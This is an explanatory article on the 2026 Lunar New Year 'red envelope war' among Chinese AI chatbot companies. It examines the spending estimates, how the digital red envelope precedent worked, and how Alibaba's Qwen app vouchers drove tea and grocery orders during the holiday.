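# The 2026 Lunar New Year giveaways by Chinese AI chatbot companies

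## The companies, their chatbots and the red envelope tradition

Around the Lunar New Year of 2026, four of China's largest technology companies paid people to use their AI chatbots. Between 26 January and 12 March, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu gave away cash, shopping vouchers and prizes through their apps. The press called this a red envelope war, or "hongbao war", after the gifts of money that Chinese families exchange at the holiday. Estimates put the total above 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion); Michigan Public (2026) reported an estimate of over $1.1 billion from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Later reports put the monthly users of Alibaba's chatbot, the Qwen app, at 203 million. The companies were copying a success from a decade earlier, when digital red envelopes made Tencent a serious payments company. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told staff that he wanted to repeat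 that success, according to the newsletter Pekingnology (2026).

### How red envelopes went digital

A red envelope (hongbao) is a gift of money for the New Year, weddings and other special occasions, usually from older relatives to younger ones. In January 2014 Tencent added a digital version to WeChat, its messaging app. Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, and the microblogging site Weibo already offered digital red envelopes, though Alipay's users had sent only 1.64 million yuan (about $270,000) that way during the previous year's festival (Global Voices, 2014).

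WeChat's version worked better because people used it in group chats. A sender put in a sum, chose how many people could take a share and posted the envelope to the group. An algorithm then split the money at random among those who opened it (TechNode, 2015). Lu (2015) pointed out in *How WeChat redefined rituals in a digital multiplatform age* that each link usually had a limited number of shares, so anyone who was slow to tap got nothing.

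According to *Technology giants in flap over gift envelopes* (Meng, 2015), WeChat counted more than 8 million participants and over 40 million envelopes in the ten days around the 2014 festival. TechNode (2015) gives a lower figure of about 5 million participants, and *The red envelope war*, from the Swiss business school IMD, gives 16 million envelopes for the year.

Tencent wanted the red envelopes to get people to link their bank cards to WeChat. It had launched WeChat Pay only in August 2013, when Alipay was already about ten years old. People had to link a card to send money. Recipients could keep small winnings in the WeChat wallet and spend them on a taxi ride or a small online purchase without linking a card. But they needed a linked card to withdraw the balance or accept an envelope above a certain size, as TechNode (2015) reported after the following year's festival. Once they had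 linked a card, they could make later payments without any more set-up. Pekingnology writes that the 2014 campaign led more than 8 million people to link a card. That is probably too high, since 8 million is WeChat's count of everyone who took part, and some of them would have received only a few yuan and never needed a card.

In 2015 Tencent took the game to television, paying the state broadcaster $7.7 million, according to IMD, to sponsor the Spring Festival Gala, the New Year's Eve show that several hundred million people watch. At set moments viewers shook their phones to win cash or coupons, worth 500 million yuan in all, from businesses such as JD.com and Huawei. WeChat recorded 11 billion shakes during the show, including 810 million in the peak minute, 10:34 pm, China Daily (2015) reported. WeChat users shared 3 billion envelopes over the whole holiday, according to Tencent's *Q1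 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015).

Alibaba competed with Tencent from the start. Alipay said it had handed out 200 million yuan over the 2014 holiday, and for 2015 it promised about 600 million, roughly a quarter in cash and the rest in merchants' coupons. It also let users post Alipay envelopes in WeChat chats, but WeChat blocked them within hours, citing "security concerns" (Meng and Li, 2015, *Red envelope fight flares among Internet giants*). Alipay then had users share a picture of a number that their friends could type into Alipay. In 2016 Alibaba outbid Tencent for the Gala with a bid of $41 million. Meng and Li also gave an industry forecast of more than 7 billion yuan in envelopes for the 2015 festival. The 2026 sums were therefore in line with what the same companies had done before, although coupons made up much of the earlier total.

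Tencent's payment arm grew from 4 percent of China's mobile payments before the 2014 red envelope campaign to 10 percent a year later, according to iResearch figures cited in *China's Web giants do battle over 'hong bao' ahead of New Year* (Girault, 2015). Alipay still had 82.6 percent, but its founder Jack Ma called the campaign a "Pearl Harbour-like attack". In its first-quarter results for 2015, Tencent (2015) credited red envelopes with "increased adoption of our payment solutions". Tencent's subsidies in early 2014 for taxi rides paid for through WeChat also helped. They were so large that cutting them back was the main reason the company's marketing costs fell by 29 percent a year later.

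Tencent's combined count of WeChat and QQ accounts with linked bank cards did not pass 200 million until September 2015, seven months after the company sponsored the Gala, according to its *Announcement of the Results* (2015). In the popular account, the sponsorship itself brought in the payment details of more than 200 million users, as the venture capital firm a16z (2020) wrote, but TechNode had called that number a rumour the week after the show. Tencent (2015) reported more than 100 million linked accounts across the two apps in March, when it published its 2014 results. When an analyst asked for an update in May, the company described healthy growth but gave no figure. Growth was still very fast, and by early 2016 an analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use in China* put WeChat Pay above 400 million users. But it depended on people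 continuing to use the service well after the holiday. A chatbot has no bank card to link, so it is unclear whether the same method can work for one.

### Four companies and their chatbots in January 2026

ByteDance, the company behind the short-video app Douyin, entered the holiday with the leading chatbot. It launched Doubao in August 2023, and within a year it was the most popular chatbot in China. By late 2025, Doubao had around 170 million monthly users, according to Pekingnology. Analysts at the Asia Society put the number at 163 million and credited the app's integration into Douyin. ByteDance had the least need to pay for users, and as of 2 February it had not announced a cash giveaway, although its three rivals had all said how much they would give away.

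Developers in many countries build on Alibaba's Qwen models, but its consumer app had lagged far behind Doubao, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem* (2026). The app's name had not helped. It started as Tongyi Qianwen in 2023 and became Tongyi in 2024, according to Caixin Global (2025). Alibaba relaunched it as Qwen, after the models, with a public beta on 17 November 2025. Alibaba (2025) announced 10 million downloads within a week.

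Alibaba (2026) made the New Year campaign possible on 15 January 2026 by connecting the Qwen app to its shopping site Taobao, its fast-delivery service, Alipay, the travel site Fliggy and the map service Amap. Users could now ask the chatbot to choose, order and pay for something, which makes it a shopping agent. Alibaba described this as a move from "AI that responds" to "AI that acts". None of its three rivals had a shopping business of that size to connect to a chatbot.

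Tencent had been "a step behind its rivals" in AI, according to Fortune (2026), even though it owns WeChat, which has more than one billion monthly users. Its chatbot, Yuanbao, grew quickly only after Tencent added a model from the startup DeepSeek. Daily users rose tenfold within a week, according to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026). Tencent also advertised Yuanbao in the countryside with loudspeaker trucks and slogans painted on walls. Yuanbao still had only about 33 million monthly users in September 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026).

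Baidu, the search company, was the first of China's big platforms to release a ChatGPT-like product, in 2023, and then lost ground to the other three. Its chatbot, Ernie, sits inside the Baidu search app, which has more than 700 million monthly users. Pekingnology explained that Ernie's own total, about 202 million, counts people who clicked the Ernie button while using Baidu search. Although that total is larger than Doubao's, it does not measure how many people set out to use a chatbot.

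| Chatbot | Company | Monthly users before the giveaways | Date of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | about 170 million | late 2025 | Pekingnology |
| Qwen app | Alibaba | over 100 million | January 2026 | Yicai Global |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | about 33 million | September 2025 | Caixin Global |
| Ernie | Baidu | about 202 million, inside Baidu search | early 2026 | Pekingnology |

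In mid-January Caixin Global (2026) compared Qwen's 100 million with 172 million for Doubao, 145 million for DeepSeek's own app and 32.9 million for Yuanbao. The DeepSeek and Yuanbao figures were four months old by then. Ten days later Caixin Global put Qwen at just over 30 million, presumably from an older count. Because the counts come from different dates, they are fairly reliable for ranking the apps (leaving Ernie aside) but not for measuring the gaps between them.

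### Why pay people to use a free app

The basic versions of these chatbots are free. Peng's *Alibaba launches free Qwen AI app in challenge to ChatGPT* reported that Alibaba released the Qwen app as a free beta. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Preps Big Revamp of Flagship AI App to Rival ChatGPT* (2025), the company planned to catch up with rivals first and "eventually earn money off individual users". Osawa's *China’s AI Giveaway War* contrasted American firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were at least trying to get on the path to profit, with the Chinese companies, which were still competing to get people to use their chatbots at all. Because a company cannot cut the price of a free app, it has to pay people if it wants to outbid its rivals.

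According to the Asia Society's analysts, the companies were competing to become the "default AI entrance", the first AI app that someone opens for everyday needs. The owner of that app can steer users towards its own shops, payment service or search results, and collect data on their behaviour that can improve its models. The analysts warned that if users left once the subsidies stopped, the companies would only have bought expensive traffic.

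The New Year is a good time to promote a chatbot, though every competitor knows this too. Hundreds of millions of people in China are already spending, sending money and arranging travel, so a chatbot that can help with any of this has an obvious first task. People are also in touch with their whole family, which helps invitations spread. Lu made this argument about WeChat in 2015, saying the holiday suited a messaging app because people were sending greetings anyway. Because of the red envelope custom, nobody needs to explain why an app is handing out money. The Gala also offers a larger audience than any advertising campaign could assemble. According to official figures, an average of about 325 million people were following it at any given minute in 2026.

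### What counts as a user

Daily active users are the people who use an app at least once on a given day, and weekly and monthly active users are those who use it at least once in a week or a month. The companies and the outside firms that track app use mostly count accounts or devices rather than people. Tencent, for instance, reports "monthly active user accounts", so someone with two accounts counts twice.

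User counts depend heavily on whether they are daily or monthly. The Qwen app had 100 million monthly users in mid-January. Just before its giveaway began on 6 February, it had 7 million daily users, according to a Reuters report cited by Pekingnology. If the two counts are comparable, which they may not be, about one in fourteen monthly users opened the app on a given day.

A giveaway widens this gap. Suppose 50 million people open an app once, collect a free drink and never return. They all count as monthly users for that month, but each counts as a daily user on only one day. Retention captures this drop-off by measuring the share of users who still use the app some time after joining. If 100 people install an app for a voucher and 20 still use it a month later, its one-month retention is 20 percent.

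### Timeline, January to March 2026

The dates come from Pekingnology and Caixin Global.

- 26 January: Baidu starts giving away 500 million yuan through Ernie, a day after it and Tencent announced their campaigns.
- 1 February: Tencent starts its 1 billion yuan giveaway on Yuanbao.
- 2 February: Alibaba announces a 3 billion yuan plan for the Qwen app, the largest of the four.
- 6 February: Alibaba's vouchers for tea and coffee go live. It plans to stop on 12 February and later extends the offer to 17 February.
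- 16 February: New Year's Eve. Doubao appears throughout the Spring Festival Gala, and ByteDance gives away cash and prizes during the show.
- 17 February: New Year's Day, and the last day of Tencent's giveaway.
- 18 February: Tencent publishes Yuanbao's user figures for the holiday.
- 12 March: Baidu's campaign ends.

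## What the 8 billion yuan was made of

The companies themselves announced 4.5 billion yuan. Alibaba promised 3 billion for the Qwen app, after Tencent had promised 1 billion and Baidu 500 million, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). ByteDance joined on 10 February with cash and more than 100,000 prizes but no stated budget, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026). (The AI-generated digest attached to that article mentions nearly 20 billion yuan, but that is for AI development and partnerships in 2026, not for the giveaway.)

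The rest of the 8 billion comes from a Morgan Stanley estimate that reached the public through press summaries. The most detailed summary is *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), published on 3 March by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. For Alibaba, the bank multiplied about 200 million orders placed through the Qwen app by the 25-yuan voucher to get 5 billion yuan, then added an unstated amount for brand marketing. It valued ByteDance's prizes at about 1.5 billion yuan but thought the company's total spending was far higher. For Tencent and Baidu, it used the announced budgets.

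These four amounts add up to exactly 8 billion. Wallstreetcn says the total of "over 8 billion" also includes media exposure and the traffic that the companies sent to their chatbots from their other apps, but it gives no amount for either. So both of these, along with ByteDance's cash prizes, must be part of the unspecified amount above 8 billion.

The bank thought spending was "likely to exceed" 8 billion yuan, but Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), published later the same day, reported 8 billion as the amount the four companies had invested. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) had already given the same total on 27 February without naming a source. Nikkei may have seen the bank's figures early, so the match is weak evidence of an independent estimate.

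### Alibaba's 5 billion

This is the largest part of the estimate and also the shakiest, because it assumes that every order used one full voucher.

About half of the orders were for drinks. Wallstreetcn reports 102 million cups of tea and coffee, and Pekingnology puts the price of a cup at Chagee, a large tea chain, at 20 yuan. If someone spends a 25-yuan voucher on a 20-yuan tea and gets no change, the subsidy is 20 yuan. A cheaper drink would lower it further, though delivery charges or a second cup in the same order could use up the rest of the voucher.

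The other orders included groceries, flights and hotel rooms. People could use the voucher for many of these, but they could also order without one. Still, most orders may well have used a voucher. Everyone who updated the app could get one, and inviting friends brought more. More than 130 million people had made their first purchase through the app by 17 February, so 200 million orders comes to only about one and a half per person.

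Alibaba's announced budget of 3 billion yuan would pay for 120 million vouchers at 25 yuan each, which matches the number of orders reported for 6 to 12 February, the original run of the offer. If every order used a full voucher, Alibaba spent its entire budget within a week. But the vouchers were only the first phase of the plan, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026), and the budget had to pay for the later phases too. If Alibaba kept to 3 billion yuan, the average subsidy on the 200 million orders was at most 15 yuan.

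Alibaba seems to have been willing to go over budget. It extended the offer, then twice extended the deadline for using the vouchers, finally to 3 March. The count of 200 million orders stops at 23 February, so it excludes any vouchers used in the last eight days.

Payment data doesn't settle the question. Alipay's AI Pay, a service for paying through AI apps, handled more than 120 million transactions in February, according to China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026), far fewer than 200 million orders. Many orders may have gone through another payment method, or the figure may be an early one, since it matches the order count for the first week.

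It is also unclear how Alibaba and the shops shared the cost of the discount. There is precedent for merchants paying, since their coupons made up most of what Alipay promised for the 2015 holiday. Alibaba may also have paid for part of the discount out of a different budget. In July 2025 its fast-delivery service began a 12-month, 50-billion-yuan programme of subsidies for shoppers and merchants (Zhang, 2025, *Alibaba's Taobao Flash to Dish Out USD7 Billion in Subsidies*). The programme was still running at New Year, and the Qwen app sent food and drink orders through the same service. Any money from that programme was a cost to Alibaba, but the company would probably have spent some of it on delivery orders even without the giveaway.

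### ByteDance's prizes

Spread over 100,000 prizes, 1.5 billion yuan is an average of 15,000 yuan each. That would be cheap for a humanoid robot or an electric car, but it is a lot for the drones and 3D printers that The Information also listed. The Mercedes-Benz prize was the right to use the car, not ownership of it, according to the digest attached to Caixin Global's article.

Wallstreetcn does not say whether the bank counted the prizes at list price. ByteDance probably paid less than list price. The robot and car makers had a reason to offer discounts, because their products appeared in a promotion tied to the country's most-watched show. Several of the products also run on Doubao's AI, so ByteDance already did business with their makers.

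But the 1.5 billion leaves out both the cash that Doubao gave away and whatever ByteDance paid for its place in the Gala. Alibaba bid $41 million for such a deal in 2016. So even if the bank overvalued the prizes, it may have been right that the whole campaign cost more than 1.5 billion.

### Tencent, Baidu and an alternative total

The bank seems to have assumed that Tencent and Baidu spent exactly what they announced. For Baidu, this was partly a forecast, because its campaign still had nine days to run when the summaries appeared.

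These doubts could bring the total down to about 5.1 billion yuan. If each of the 102 million cups was a separate order with a 20-yuan discount, those discounts came to 2.04 billion yuan. If half of the remaining 98 million orders used a 25-yuan voucher, they added 1.23 billion. If the shops paid a fifth of the combined discount, Alibaba's share was about 2.6 billion. If ByteDance bought its prizes for two thirds of the bank's valuation, they cost 1 billion. The total leaves the Tencent and Baidu figures unchanged.

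| Company | Announced (billion yuan) | Morgan Stanley's estimate | Alternative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3.0 | over 5.0 | 2.6 |
| ByteDance | no figure | well over 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Tencent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Baidu | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | over 8.0 | 5.1 |

The assumptions in the alternative case are guesses, but they are no less plausible than assuming a full voucher on every order, and they cut the total by more than a third, to 5.1 billion yuan. Neither total includes publicity, such as Alibaba's sponsorship of four provincial New Year galas, which Pekingnology reported. The gifts alone probably cost between 5 and 8 billion yuan, and the campaigns as a whole could have cost more than 8 billion.

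### What the companies' accounts show

Alibaba's sales and marketing costs rose to 53.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, from 36.2 billion a year earlier. Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to the company's fast-delivery business and to "user acquisition of Qwen app", but gives no separate figure for the New Year campaign. The group of businesses that includes the Qwen app lost 21.2 billion yuan on the company's adjusted measure, against 3.4 billion a year earlier. That loss also includes spending on AI models, as finance chief Toby Xu told analysts in a call transcribed by VectorShift, so it doesn't measure the cost of the giveaway. Some of the discount may not appear under marketing, because Alibaba subtracts certain delivery subsidies from its revenue. These accounts are therefore consistent with a campaign of either 3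 billion or 5 billion yuan.

Dolphin Research's *Alibaba 4QFY26 First Take* (2026) put the cost of the Qwen giveaways and related delivery offers at more than 5 billion yuan. It attributed the number to "some foreign bank estimates", so the number probably comes from Morgan Stanley and isn't independent support for the bank's estimate.

Tencent's accounts give more useful information. Tencent (2026) reported an adjusted operating profit of 75.6 billion yuan for the first quarter, or 84.4 billion without its new AI products, which include Yuanbao. Those products therefore cost it 8.8 billion yuan after any revenue they brought in. This is a very loose upper limit on the cost of the giveaway, but the same calculation for the previous quarter gives 7 billion. The increase of 1.8 billion could include a giveaway of about 1 billion, but probably not one several times larger, unless Tencent cut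 its other AI spending at the same time. Tencent's marketing costs also rose by 44 percent from a year earlier, to 11.3 billion yuan, but Longport reported that this money was spent mainly on promoting both AI apps and new games.

### Why the total is both $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion

Alibaba's results use a rate of about 6.90 yuan to the dollar, which makes 8 billion yuan $1.16 billion. Nikkei Asia rounded this up to $1.2 billion, while Michigan Public reported the same sum as "over $1.1 billion".

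News outlets also used different exchange rates. Reuters converted Alibaba's 3 billion yuan to $431 million. A day later, Chen's *Alibaba to Spend USD420 Million Over Chinese New Year* gave $420 million, at about 7.14 yuan to the dollar. After the holiday, *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* gave $436.95 million, at about 6.87. At these rates, 8 billion yuan is worth between $1.12 billion and $1.17 billion, a range far smaller than the uncertainty about the amount in yuan.

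### Why "coupons" is the wrong word

Press reports often called the gifts coupons. For example, *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* described Tencent's campaign as a "coupon giveaway", although Wallstreetcn and others reported that Tencent gave out cash. Nikkei Asia instead described the whole 8 billion yuan as money for "red envelope" incentives, although more than half of it was Alibaba's vouchers.

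A cash red envelope of 25 yuan costs the company 25 yuan once someone claims it, while a 25-yuan voucher costs at most that much, and nothing if it expires unused. A prize costs whatever the company paid the maker. Users receive none of the money spent on publicity, and Alibaba may not pay anyone when it promotes the Qwen app inside Taobao. It is therefore wrong to treat the 8 billion yuan as money that users received.

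### Compared with earlier holidays

Even 8 billion yuan would not be a record. According to Tongji University's *全国人均14元：互联网巨头掀起牛年春节红包大战* (2021), a digest of financial news, Chinese internet platforms of all kinds gave away nearly 11 billion yuan at the 2021 New Year and about 6 billion in 2020. The 2021 total includes cash, coupons and shopping subsidies from seven platforms but excludes Taobao, which promised at least 2 billion more.

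The 2021 total adds up what platforms announced, so the fair comparison is with the 4.5 billion yuan that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu announced in 2026. That is less than half the 2021 total, although the 2026 campaigns came from fewer companies and promoted only chatbots. In 2021, Baidu alone promised 2.2 billion yuan, more than four times its 2026 budget for Ernie, and Douyin, ByteDance's video app, promised 2 billion.

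The typical gift had grown. Alipay's best-known New Year game asks users to collect a set of five cards and splits a cash pool among everyone who completes it. Few people completed the set in 2016, so the average winner received about 272 yuan. By 2020 so many people were completing it that the average had dropped below 1.6 yuan. One Qwen voucher bought a cup of tea at Chagee, which cost more than four payouts of that size.

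## How Alibaba's vouchers worked

Anyone who updated the Qwen app and logged in received a voucher worth 25 yuan. According to Pekingnology, it covered a tea or coffee at more than 300,000 shops, but only if the user placed the order inside the chat. Unlike a cash gift, which people can keep without using the app further, the voucher required them to buy something through the chatbot at least once to benefit.

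### Ordering one cup of tea

After installing the update, users first linked their Taobao accounts to the Qwen app, as a Yicai Global reporter did when testing the service in January. If they already used Alipay, the app had their location and delivery address.

She then types or says, "I want to order a milk tea." The language model has to recognise this as an order rather than a question about tea, and work out what other details the order needs. The app then shows her drinks from nearby shops listed on Taobao Instant Commerce, Alibaba's fast-delivery service, which the company renamed from Ele.me in late 2025. (Some outlets translate the new name as Taobao Flash Sale.) When Yicai Global asked for a coffee, Qwen suggested an Americano from Luckin, a large coffee chain, and a delivery address.

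The user picks a drink and tells the chatbot how she likes it, for example with less sugar. The model changes the order to match. When she taps "Choose it", the app applies the available discounts without her entering a code. Alipay then handles the payment within the chat. Alibaba requires her to confirm the payment explicitly, so the model can't spend her money on its own. If she uses a 25-yuan voucher on a 20-yuan tea, she pays nothing unless there is a delivery charge.

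Taobao Instant Commerce then passes the order to the shop as it would any other, the staff make the tea and a rider brings it to her door. The model replaces the menus and buttons of a delivery app. Alibaba already had the shops, riders and payment system, so it could offer the service nationwide three weeks after opening it for public testing.

An order took two or three exchanges with the chatbot, less than half the usual number of steps in a conventional app, according to the Hangzhou government's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026). This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage, because an exchange can mean typing a sentence, while a step in an app is often a single tap. Someone who always orders the same drink may well find the delivery app quicker. The chatbot is more useful for orders that are tedious to enter in an app. At the January launch,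 Wu Jia, the Alibaba vice president who runs the Qwen app, asked it for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain, and they arrived shortly afterwards.

During the giveaway, Qwen placed orders through Alibaba's own services. In June 2026, Alibaba opened the app to outside businesses, and KFC, Luckin and the tea chain Mixue joined with their own branded agents (Wu, 2026, *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents*).

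### Inviting friends

Users got the first voucher just for logging in. They could earn up to 20 more by inviting new users, for a total of 525 yuan, according to Huanqiu's *千问呼吁:先集满21张免单卡 再慢慢错峰下单* (2026). Each new user also got a voucher, probably the same one everybody received for logging in, since Huanqiu counts only one voucher per person that didn't depend on inviting anyone. If so, each invited user cost up to 50 yuan in vouchers, half for the newcomer and half for the person who sent the invitation.

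A rule like this can spread an app very quickly. Offering a friend a free drink is easier than asking for a favour, and the friend then has the same reason to invite others. If every newcomer brings in two more, a single user leads to more than a thousand newcomers in the tenth round. The chain dies out if newcomers bring in fewer than one person each on average, which has to happen eventually because each person can be a new user only once.

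People hurried to send invitations. Huanqiu quoted users who said that speed was everything while invitations were still fairly easy, and that you had to be the first to act in the family group chat. Alibaba also encouraged them to rush by entering anyone who brought in three friends in one day into a draw for prizes worth up to 10,000 yuan, according to Chen (2026), in *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*. People sent invitations even though WeChat, the obvious place to send them, blocked the links.

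Few people could have earned all 21 vouchers. Everyone got one for logging in and another for each new user they invited. There could not be more invitation vouchers than new users, so the average was at most two vouchers per person. For every user who earned all 21, many others must have had only one.

### 6 February

Alibaba started with a quiet trial at midnight, releasing 50,000 vouchers that it expected to last until 6 am. Users claimed them all in eight minutes. Wu Jia described the night in an interview nine days later, reported in Deep News' *Qianwen President Wu Jia*. People were still ordering at one and two in the morning, and the whole team had to work through the night.

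By Alibaba's count, orders passed 1 million within three hours of the campaign opening to everyone, 5 million within five and 10 million within nine. Chen reported the first figure as a million milk tea vouchers given away, but people could keep a voucher for later, so vouchers given away are not the same as orders. The total for the day was 15 million. The table shows how many orders were added between each of Alibaba's published totals and the next, through to the last count on 23 February.

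| Period | Orders added | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| First three hours | 1 million | 0.3 million an hour |
| Next two hours | 4 million | 2 million an hour |
| Next four hours | 5 million | 1.25 million an hour |
| Other hours of 6 February | about 5 million | unknown |
| 7 to 11 February | about 105 million | 21 million a day |
| 12 to 23 February | nearly 80 million | under 7 million a day |

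Orders slowed after the fifth hour, and technical trouble is one likely reason. Users in several parts of China couldn't open the event page, and Alibaba told Chen's news service, Yicai, that it was "urgently adding resources". Shops may also have stopped accepting orders they couldn't fill.

Wu Jia said that Alibaba had forecast only 1 million orders for the day. That seems low for the size of the budget. At that rate, the first wave of the campaign, planned for 6 to 12 February, would have used about 7 million of the 120 million vouchers that Alibaba could pay for. Perhaps Alibaba meant to spend most of the money later, since the plan also included cash and free travel bookings. Or the forecast may have been cautious, which made for better publicity when orders reached fifteen times that number.

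On 7 February Alibaba tried to slow the rate of orders by suggesting on Weibo that users collect all 21 vouchers first and then spend them gradually, outside the busy hours. It also moved the deadline for using them from 23 to 28 February and promised that everyone would get to use theirs. This probably eased the pressure that weekend, but it also encouraged users to send more invitations, which led to more orders later.

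On Sunday 8 February, Alibaba announced that the chatbot was overloaded, and it temporarily stopped issuing vouchers, according to a Reuters report carried in Malay Mail's *Qwen hits capacity* (2026). When Reuters tried to buy things through the app on Monday, it was repeatedly refused. One refusal began, "Everyone's enthusiasm for experiencing AI shopping is too high!" Reuters reported the pause only after the weekend, although some later accounts date both the crash and the pause to launch day.

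The disruption can't have stopped most orders for long. Alibaba counted more than 120 million orders from 6 to 11 February, so the five days after the launch averaged 21 million each, compared with 15 million on the first day. People who already held vouchers could presumably still use them whenever the app worked.

### In the shops

If all 15 million orders on the first day had been for drinks, and the 300,000 shops had shared them equally, each shop would have received 50 extra orders. A shop could probably manage that over a full day, but the orders didn't arrive evenly, and people who can choose any tea shop tend to choose well-known chains.

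Caixin Global published a photograph of delivery riders lined up outside a milk-tea shop in Zhengzhou on 6 February. Similar pictures and videos went viral over the weekend, many showing shops overwhelmed by delivery workers, according to Global Times' *AI giants ramp up user competition* (2026). Since people share pictures of the worst queues, the images show that some shops couldn't cope but not how many.

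Alibaba's advice that weekend is better evidence of a wider shortage. The company pointed users to Freshippo, its supermarket chain, because delivery capacity for Freshippo orders was "relatively ample", which suggests that capacity for drinks was more limited. Alibaba could add servers within hours, but tea shops couldn't train more staff that quickly, so the app could take orders far faster than people could fill them. The shops gained sales, though how much they earned depends on how they split the cost of the discount with Alibaba.

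### From tea to cinema tickets

On launch day, Alibaba said people could use the vouchers for meals, eggs, vegetables, snacks and in-store supermarket purchases as well as drinks, Global Times reported. From 6 February, the company connected three more of Alibaba's businesses to the app: Freshippo, the online grocer Tmall Supermarket and the ticketing platform Damai. Alibaba had advertised free milk tea, and most people chose that first.

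On 11 February, Alibaba's travel site, Fliggy, and more than 40 brands, including China Southern Airlines and Shanghai Disney Resort, introduced discounts of up to 300 yuan on travel bookings made through the Qwen app, according to Deep News' *Longest Spring Festival Holiday Approaches*. Because these discounts were separate from the vouchers, travel orders aren't necessarily evidence of voucher use.

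The second wave was due to start on 13 February with cash red envelopes of up to 2,888 yuan. At 3 pm the next day, Alibaba unexpectedly also brought back the vouchers. Each user could claim ten more until New Year's Day, 17 February, and these also paid for cinema tickets and attraction passes, according to Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days*. A user who collected every voucher from both rounds would have had 31, worth 775 yuan in total. Alibaba later extended the deadline for using vouchers again, from 28 February to 3 March.

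According to Wu Jia, spending had already gone well beyond the announced budget of 3 billion yuan by 15 February. (The English version of the interview misprints the budget as 30 billion.) His remark makes the low estimate of 2.6 billion yuan for Alibaba's share of the voucher cost less likely but doesn't rule it out, because he may have included publicity, computing or whatever the shops paid. Still, a total above 3 billion looks more likely than one below it.

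In January the Qwen app could recommend goods from Taobao, but users had to go to Taobao itself to pay. Wu Jia said in mid-February that his team was still working on AI-assisted shopping there, along with ride-hailing and mobile top-ups. So the giveaway mainly tested the shopping agent on cheap, standard purchases such as tea, where a wrong order matters little, especially if the drink is free. It gave little evidence of whether people would let a chatbot choose a washing machine or a coat that has to fit.

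### What people ordered

Alibaba reported a total of nearly 200 million orders over the holiday. The Hangzhou government and most news reports repeated the company's data, so they don't independently confirm the total.

Payment figures partly support Alibaba's first big order count. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, said that its AI Pay service handled more than 120 million transactions from 5 to 11 February, according to WiT's *Ant Group’s Alipay AI Pay and AI Health App AQ* (2026). Alibaba's count was the same number for almost the same week. China Daily's figure of 120 million transactions for February therefore covered only one week, so it doesn't conflict with the figure of 200 million orders. However, the payment and order figures don't measure exactly the same thing, because AI Pay also works in Luckin's own ordering service and on smart glasses, and Ant is not an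 independent source.

It is unclear how many people bought something. More than 130 million people had tried shopping with Qwen by 17 February, according to KrASIA's *Qwen sees 130 million AI shoppers*, but AI Pay did not reach 100 million users until 23 February. At least 30 million people must therefore have paid some other way, used a relative's Alipay account or never completed an order. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) refers to about 140 million users who had a "first AI-driven shopping experience" by the end of February, which could include all three groups. The Hangzhou government's statement that roughly one in ten people in China tried the service is therefore safer than a claim that one in ten bought something.

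Drinks are the only category with a detailed count. By 23 February, customers had ordered 102 million cups: 55 million of milk tea, 35.16 million of fruit tea and 11.38 million of coffee. Drinks made up at most about half of all orders, since each drink order included at least one cup.

The same figures include more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs, which the Hangzhou government compared to a year's consumption in a medium-sized county. If the eggs came in boxes of 30, weighing perhaps 1.6 kilograms each, there would be just under 2 million boxes, equal to about 1 percent of all orders. With boxes of ten, the share would be about 3 percent. Most of the other orders were presumably meals and groceries, with some tickets and travel, but Alibaba's published figures don't break them down by type.

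For travel and entertainment, the company gave growth rates instead. KrASIA reported that ticket orders rose 22-fold in two days, transport bookings more than sevenfold and cinema tickets 372-fold. Hotel demand rose by more than four times and flight demand by nearly three times, according to Huanqiu's *全国政协委员陆铭:千问春节下单近2亿次,证明“AI+消费”巨大潜力* (2026), which presented the figures alongside an economist's praise for AI shopping.

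These increases start from a very small base, because Alibaba had connected its ticketing platform to the app only on 6 February. Without the starting number, it is impossible to tell how many cinema tickets a 372-fold rise represents. It would mean about 37,000 a day if the app sold 100 a day at first, or 372,000 if it sold 1,000. New Year is also a peak season for cinemas and travel in China, so some of the growth would have come without any vouchers.

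*AI购物时代开启!千问6天AI订单量破1.2亿单* (Cui, 2026) reports that users made 4.1 billion requests beginning "Qwen, help me" in the first six days. That is about 34 for every order, far more than the two or three exchanges that an order supposedly took. People also asked the chatbot to write New Year greetings, make slides, do homework and translate documents. Some of the requests may have been repeated attempts to buy tea while the system was overloaded.

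Ordering slowed by about two thirds after 11 February, even though Alibaba handed out a second round of vouchers, partly because many shops close and riders go home for the holiday. Free tea explains the earlier surge much better than Qwen3.5-Plus, the new model that the Hangzhou government credited. Alibaba released that model on 16 February, after the busiest days, when the app had been running on the older Qwen3.

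### Who ordered

Nearly half of the orders in the first six days came from counties and rural areas, according to Wang (2026), writing for Alibaba's own news site, Alizila. Millions of city workers return to their home towns for New Year, and Cui linked the rural orders to that journey. If an office worker from Shanghai orders tea while visiting her parents in the countryside, the order counts as rural, so the share may overstate the app's reach beyond the big cities. A separate claim in Huanqiu, that orders from smaller cities rose 782-fold, has the same problem as the cinema tickets.

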